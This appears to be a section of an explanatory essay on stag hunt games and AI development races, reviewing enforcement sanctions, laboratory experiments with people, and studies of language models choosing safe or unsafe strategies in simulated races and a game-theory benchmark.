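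The table assumes that the rival always notices a breach after one round. If the rival never notices some breaches, even the efficient sanction in the last row becomes much less effective.

| Chance that the rival notices | Committed safety favoured over cheats above |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 25% | 0.64 |
| 0% | 0.78 |

The chance of spotting cheating must be at least about 59% for committed safety to be favoured over cheats wherever it is favoured over refusers. Below that, the chance of spotting cheating limits where committed safety is favoured over both.

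A sanction must also come early enough. An unpunished cheat finishes after 67 rounds. If its rival discovers the breach after round 36, the cheat is far enough ahead to win despite the efficient sanction. An institution that slows the cheat by the same amount without slowing the rival can still prevent this if it acts by round 50. Neither sanction works against a developer that keeps its word until the final round. Only a penalty that can take away the prize afterwards, such as an order to give up the profits, would deter such a developer.

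A rival might also choose not to punish. With the efficient sanction it would punish, because doing so lets it win a race it would otherwise lose. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the target, the punisher loses the race either way and gains nothing. An outside enforcer is then needed, and Han and colleagues expect that a global race would require an international one. They regard enforcement as what separates their proposal from ordinary voluntary codes of conduct.

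New York's RAISE Act will penalise developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which is close to one part of this scheme, but its fines are far too small to make a developer that cheats lose the race.

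## What people and AI models do in these games

The arguments for expecting the risk-dominant outcome all rest on assumptions about how players reason or learn. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, so we know which game the players are in and can observe what they do. Most of these experiments give the strategies neutral labels. In this section, Safe means the cooperative strategy (hunting stag) and Unsafe means the cautious one (hunting hare).

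### Three stag hunts that require the same trust

Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games with an indifference belief of 80%, meaning that a player does better with Safe only if more than 80% sure that the other player will choose it. Unsafe/Unsafe is therefore risk-dominant in all three. Each group of eight played one of the games for 75 rounds, with partners chosen at random each round. The table scales the payoffs so that R is 45 and S is 0.

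| T | P | Loss at Safe/Safe | Loss at Unsafe/Unsafe | Safe in round 1 | Safe in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 53% | 31% |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 75% | 71% |

The percentages come from Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, who pooled the data from eight stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. (The last row also includes a later experiment with the same payoffs.)

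The middle game is almost identical to the AI race at a disaster risk of 0.7. Multiplying its payoffs by 1.13 gives R = 51, S = 0, T = 45 and P = 23, and the race with s = 1.5 has payoffs of 51, 0.6, 45.7 and 23.1. The sum rule favours Unsafe by a wide margin, yet 70% of participants began with Safe and more than half were still choosing it in round 8. By then the groups had diverged, with one Safe player out of eight in one group and seven in another.

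Two features of the first game could explain why people moved away from Safe so much faster there. Choosing the wrong strategy loses players more, so they may learn sooner to avoid it. Unsafe is also close to a sure thing, paying 35 or 40, while in the third game it pays anything from 12 to 42. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* tested both explanations. When the experimenters increased the loss from a wrong choice but held the relative spread of the two strategies' payoffs constant, behaviour did not change. When they made Unsafe more certain relative to Safe, many more people chose it.

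Summarising a payoff table by its indifference belief can leave out information that affects behaviour. Two industries could need the same level of trust and still behave differently, because skipping precautions brings a steady income in one and an uncertain income in the other.

### How often the sum rule picks the right strategy

The older experiments test risk dominance unevenly, because only two of the 18 versions in the pooled data made Safe/Safe risk-dominant. In those two, 96% and 100% of participants chose Safe by round 8, though the 100% comes from a single group of ten. Where Unsafe/Unsafe was risk-dominant, the share choosing Safe ranged from 0% to 100% across groups.

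Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a more balanced experiment with 16 stag hunts, half of them with Safe/Safe as the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the main version, 70 students at Brown University played all 16 games in each of 15 rounds, and never met the same partner in two rounds. R was always 90 and P always 60. These are nine of the games:

| T | S | Belief needed to choose Safe | Risk-dominant | Safe in round 1 | Safe in round 15 |
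|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | Safe/Safe | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 40 | 31% | Safe/Safe | 84% | 96% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | Safe/Safe | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | Safe/Safe | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | Safe/Safe | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 10 | 53% | Unsafe/Unsafe | 43% | 19% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | Unsafe/Unsafe | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | Unsafe/Unsafe | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | Unsafe/Unsafe | 40% | 9% |

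Risk dominance predicted the majority's choice well, though it uses only a game's four payoffs and no information about the players. By round 15, the majority chose the risk-dominant strategy in 14 of the 16 games. One game split evenly, and in one (T = 45, S = 20) the majority chose the other strategy.

Close to the boundary, though, the rule doesn't predict choices well. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, more than 90% of one group ended up choosing Safe, but fewer than 20% of another group did. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose Safe, and that the size of the basin of attraction is more informative. More people choose Safe when it requires less trust, and experience strengthens this pattern.

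Risk aversion probably doesn't explain why people chose Unsafe. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by paying another 70 students in lottery tickets, so that a player's points set their chance of winning $35. Each extra point raised that chance by the same amount, so even a risk-averse player had no reason to prefer a certain number of points to a gamble with the same average. The results were nearly the same. With only $35 at stake, though, the experiment is weak evidence about how a company would decide whether to bet its survival on a rival's restraint.

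The setting affected choices more than attitudes to risk did. Dal Bó and colleagues had new groups play two of the 16 games, each on its own. In both games, participants chose Safe significantly more often than the earlier group had. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, only a fifth of the earlier group had ended with Safe. When the game was played on its own, Safe became common and grew more so with experience, even though Unsafe/Unsafe was risk-dominant.

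Giving people a single, more complicated game with five strategies did not lower the share choosing Safe, so the extra effort of playing 16 games at once may not explain the difference. There was some evidence of spillovers between the games instead. In the first round, people were more likely to choose Safe in a game if the neighbouring games on the screen required little trust.

For AI developers, this makes it risky to analyse one safety decision in isolation. Companies also compete over staff, customers and computing power, and the expectations they form of each other there could affect their safety decisions, though the experiments don't show in which direction. Among the older experiments that required 80% confidence, people chose Safe more often when they could expect to meet the same partner more times, which suggests that repeated contact helps.

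### When players see slightly different information

According to the global-games argument, only one outcome is possible when each player's information contains a small private error, but both outcomes can be possible when players share the same information. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested this with groups of 15 people in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Each person chose repeatedly between a certain payment and a risky option that paid more, but only if enough others also chose it. In some groups everyone saw the true conditions, and in others each person saw only a private estimate of them.

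Whether they had shared information or private estimates, most participants used a cutoff, taking the risky option only when conditions looked good enough. Groups with shared information tended to settle on cutoffs that allowed more joint risk-taking than the global-games prediction, which put them closer to the payoff-dominant outcome. Their behaviour was no harder to predict than that of groups with private estimates.

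Shared information moved people towards the better equilibrium, which is mildly reassuring about published risk assessments. But the participants had no reason to doubt what the experimenter told them, whereas AI companies publicly disagree about how dangerous their systems are.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

When a prisoner's dilemma is repeated, the choice between conditional cooperation and constant defection can become a stag hunt. Laboratory evidence supports risk dominance better in these repeated games than in one-shot games, though still only as a threshold, not as a forecast of what players will do.

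Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that when the future mattered too little for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation fell to low levels as participants gained experience, as it does in one-shot dilemmas.

The later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette covers experiments from fifteen articles. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, its main pattern is that few people cooperate when conditional cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and making it slightly less risky hardly helps. Once conditional cooperation is risk-dominant, people cooperate more the less trust it requires.

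In the repeated dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, conditional safety becomes an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.5 and risk-dominant at 0.75. If developers behaved like these participants, a policy that raised the discount factor from 0.55 to 0.7 would achieve very little, while the same increase from 0.75 to 0.9 could achieve a lot. A regulator who judged such a policy by the effect of its first small increases might abandon it too early.

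Experimenters in these studies usually keep the payoffs fixed from round to round and show each player exactly what the other did. AI developers have neither fixed payoffs nor an exact view of what their rivals do, so the survey's pattern is best read as describing what happens when monitoring works.

### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested people in a game much closer to the AI race models. Pairs of online participants played as two companies developing a technology. In each round, a Safe company advanced one step and an Unsafe one advanced 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

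Each round also paid a little, with the same payoffs as in Han and colleagues' model. Players earned 1 each if both were Safe and 2 each if both were Unsafe. If only one was Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. A winner could then lose everything it had earned in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

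For two players who stick to one strategy throughout, the expected payoffs are:

- R = 50 + 9 × 1 = 59
- S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4
- T = (1 − p_r) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6 × (1 − p_r)
- P = (1 − p_r) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68 × (1 − p_r)

Both Safe/Safe and Unsafe/Unsafe are equilibria when the maximum risk p_r is between 0.515 and 0.921. The sum rule favours Safe when 64.4 exceeds 189.6 × (1 − p_r), which means p_r is above 0.66. Of the experiment's two higher risk levels, one is below 0.66 and the other is above it.

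| Maximum risk | T | P | Game | Sum rule favours | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | Unsafe dominant | Unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | Stag hunt, Safe needs 68% confidence | Unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | Stag hunt, Safe needs 3% confidence | Safe | 56% |

The last column covers 338 participants from the second round onwards. Raising the risk from 60% to 90% should have moved people from Unsafe to Safe, but it had no detectable effect. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned this comparison in advance. Choices at 10% differed from those at the two higher levels by only about eight percentage points, and the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results.

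The table leaves out the best way to beat a Safe rival, so the failure does not quite refute risk dominance. Participants could change strategy every round, and a player who is Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Over nine rounds at a maximum risk of 90%, this player has a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing Safe and 12 for always playing Unsafe. This fits Fernández Domingos and Han's finding that always playing Safe is never an equilibrium once players can adapt.

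Because only winners can suffer a setback, losing the race can be better than winning it. At a 90% risk, a player who starts Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race. Over nine rounds, that player is certain to keep 16.6 points, while the rival wins the prize but has an expected score of 11.8.

The study's evolutionary model includes strategies that copy the rival's last move, but it still predicts poorly when success strongly influences which strategies players adopt. It then predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and almost none at 90%. To come close to the actual choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make success 200 times less influential and let players pick strategies at random 5% of the time. Because they chose those settings to fit the data, the fit is not independent evidence for the model.

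### The rival's last move, and falling behind

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a regression that controlled for race position and the player's own last move. For a player with otherwise even odds, that means a probability of about 70% instead of 50%. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices.

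The study has weaker evidence for the idea behind its title, that falling behind makes people careless. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, being behind did not make the player more likely to choose Unsafe again.

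Fernández Domingos and Han found all of these patterns in analyses they ran after their planned tests had failed. They caution that the patterns are associations. A player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the apparent effect of a rival's last move may partly be due to earlier events.

The comparison between risk levels is less reliable because the three groups played on different dates and differed in make-up. South Africans were 69% of the group playing at 10% risk and 23% of the group playing at 60% risk. Nationality did not predict choices in the regressions, but random assignment would have guarded better against differences between the groups.

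The experiment's most useful evidence about companies is its finding on reciprocity. If people who could earn £2 for winning match a stranger's carelessness within one round, managers with far more to lose plausibly feel the same pressure, and other companies could copy a single visible lapse. The experiment is much less useful for estimating how companies respond to danger, because a company considering a 90% chance of ruin would have specialists work out the odds, and its directors would be answerable for the result. The game also has no regulator and no public to harm.

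### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play the same race, with copies of one model playing both companies. Each model played 30 races. For five of the models, the study reports the share of Unsafe choices at each risk level, based on ten races per level.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
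| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the five models makes the switch that the sum rule predicts, from mostly Unsafe to mostly Safe between 60% and 90%. The Gemini models do choose Safe more often as the risk rises, but the two GPT models' choices barely change.

Claude Opus 5 behaved differently. It chose Unsafe in almost every decision at 10% and in almost none at 90%. Its Unsafe rate in the opening rounds averaged 33% across the three levels, which implies that it also chose Safe at 60%. At that level the sum rule favours Unsafe, but Safe/Safe gives each player 59 and Unsafe/Unsafe only 27. So among strategies that stay fixed for the whole race, Claude Opus 5 followed payoff dominance. This makes sense for a model playing against itself, because two identical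 copies that see the same situation will usually make the same choice. Only Safe/Safe and Unsafe/Unsafe are then realistic outcomes. This gives no reason to expect the same restraint against a different company's model.

Similar averages can also come from very different behaviour. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did. But when the researchers trained a classifier to predict each population's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe far less often than people did, but it was the closest to them in how much it responded to the rival's last move, at 51%.

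It is uncertain whether the models understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In a separate test, giving a model the arithmetic for the current round raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. A model that can't calculate payoffs isn't choosing a strategy because it is risk-dominant, even if its choices match the risk-dominant strategy.

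For some models, instructions had a much larger effect than the level of risk. The researchers told each model how much appetite for risk its executive character had, on a six-step scale. Moving from the lowest step to the highest raised Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing the maximum risk shifted the rate of Unsafe choices by less than ten points for the two GPT models in the table, but by nearly 100 for Claude Opus 5. If a company lets AI agents make decisions about testing or release, the wording of their instructions may therefore matter as much as their incentives, and anyone trying to predict those decisions should examine both.

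The study also ran races with three, four and five companies. Theory predicts that more competitors make Safe harder to sustain. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, but the study ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

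### Stag hunts against prisoner's dilemmas

A player who cares only about its own payoff should cooperate more in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas, where it has no reason to choose Safe even if it trusts its rival to do so. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this with 15 language models. The benchmark has 1,535 short stories about dangerous situations, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision.

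Two copies of a model play each story. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, which in both games is mutual cooperation.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

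Gemini 3 Flash follows the textbook pattern. It rarely cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting is always better for the player, and usually cooperates in stag hunts, where cooperating is best if the other player does too. Nine of the 15 models lean the same way, some only slightly. Five cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemmas, by 28 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. A selfish player would not do this, and a player who cared about the total payoff should cooperate at least as often in a stag hunt as in a dilemma. These five models are evidently responding to something in the stories other than the listed payoffs.

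The way the games are presented accounts for part of the result. The standard stories describe the outcomes in words. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs, cooperative outcomes in the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, models chose the dominant strategy, defection, 91% of the time. A test with only payoff tables would therefore make the same models look much less cooperative than one with realistic descriptions, and it isn't clear which is closer to what a deployed agent will see.

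The benchmark does not yet test risk dominance, because the 57% average combines all the stag hunts, whether or not Safe/Safe is risk-dominant. Each story comes with numerical payoffs, so a researcher could sort the 317 stories with the sum rule and see whether models cooperate more when the rule favours Safe. But a language model also wrote those numbers, and the automatic check covers only the order of the payoffs, which doesn't determine which equilibrium is risk-dominant.

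Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the stories, such as messages between players or binding contracts. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side helped most, raising the share of best outcomes across all games by 31 percentage points. Messages did harm in the games of chicken, where models that heard the other side would give way often pressed ahead, and mutual disasters rose from 6% to 26%. An agreement that reassures developers in a stag hunt could therefore backfire if the game is really chicken.

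All the models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and each institution existed only as a paragraph of text that the models had no reason to doubt. The main scores come from models playing copies of themselves. When different models played each other, scores were six points lower on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. AI agents acting for rival companies would usually face different models.
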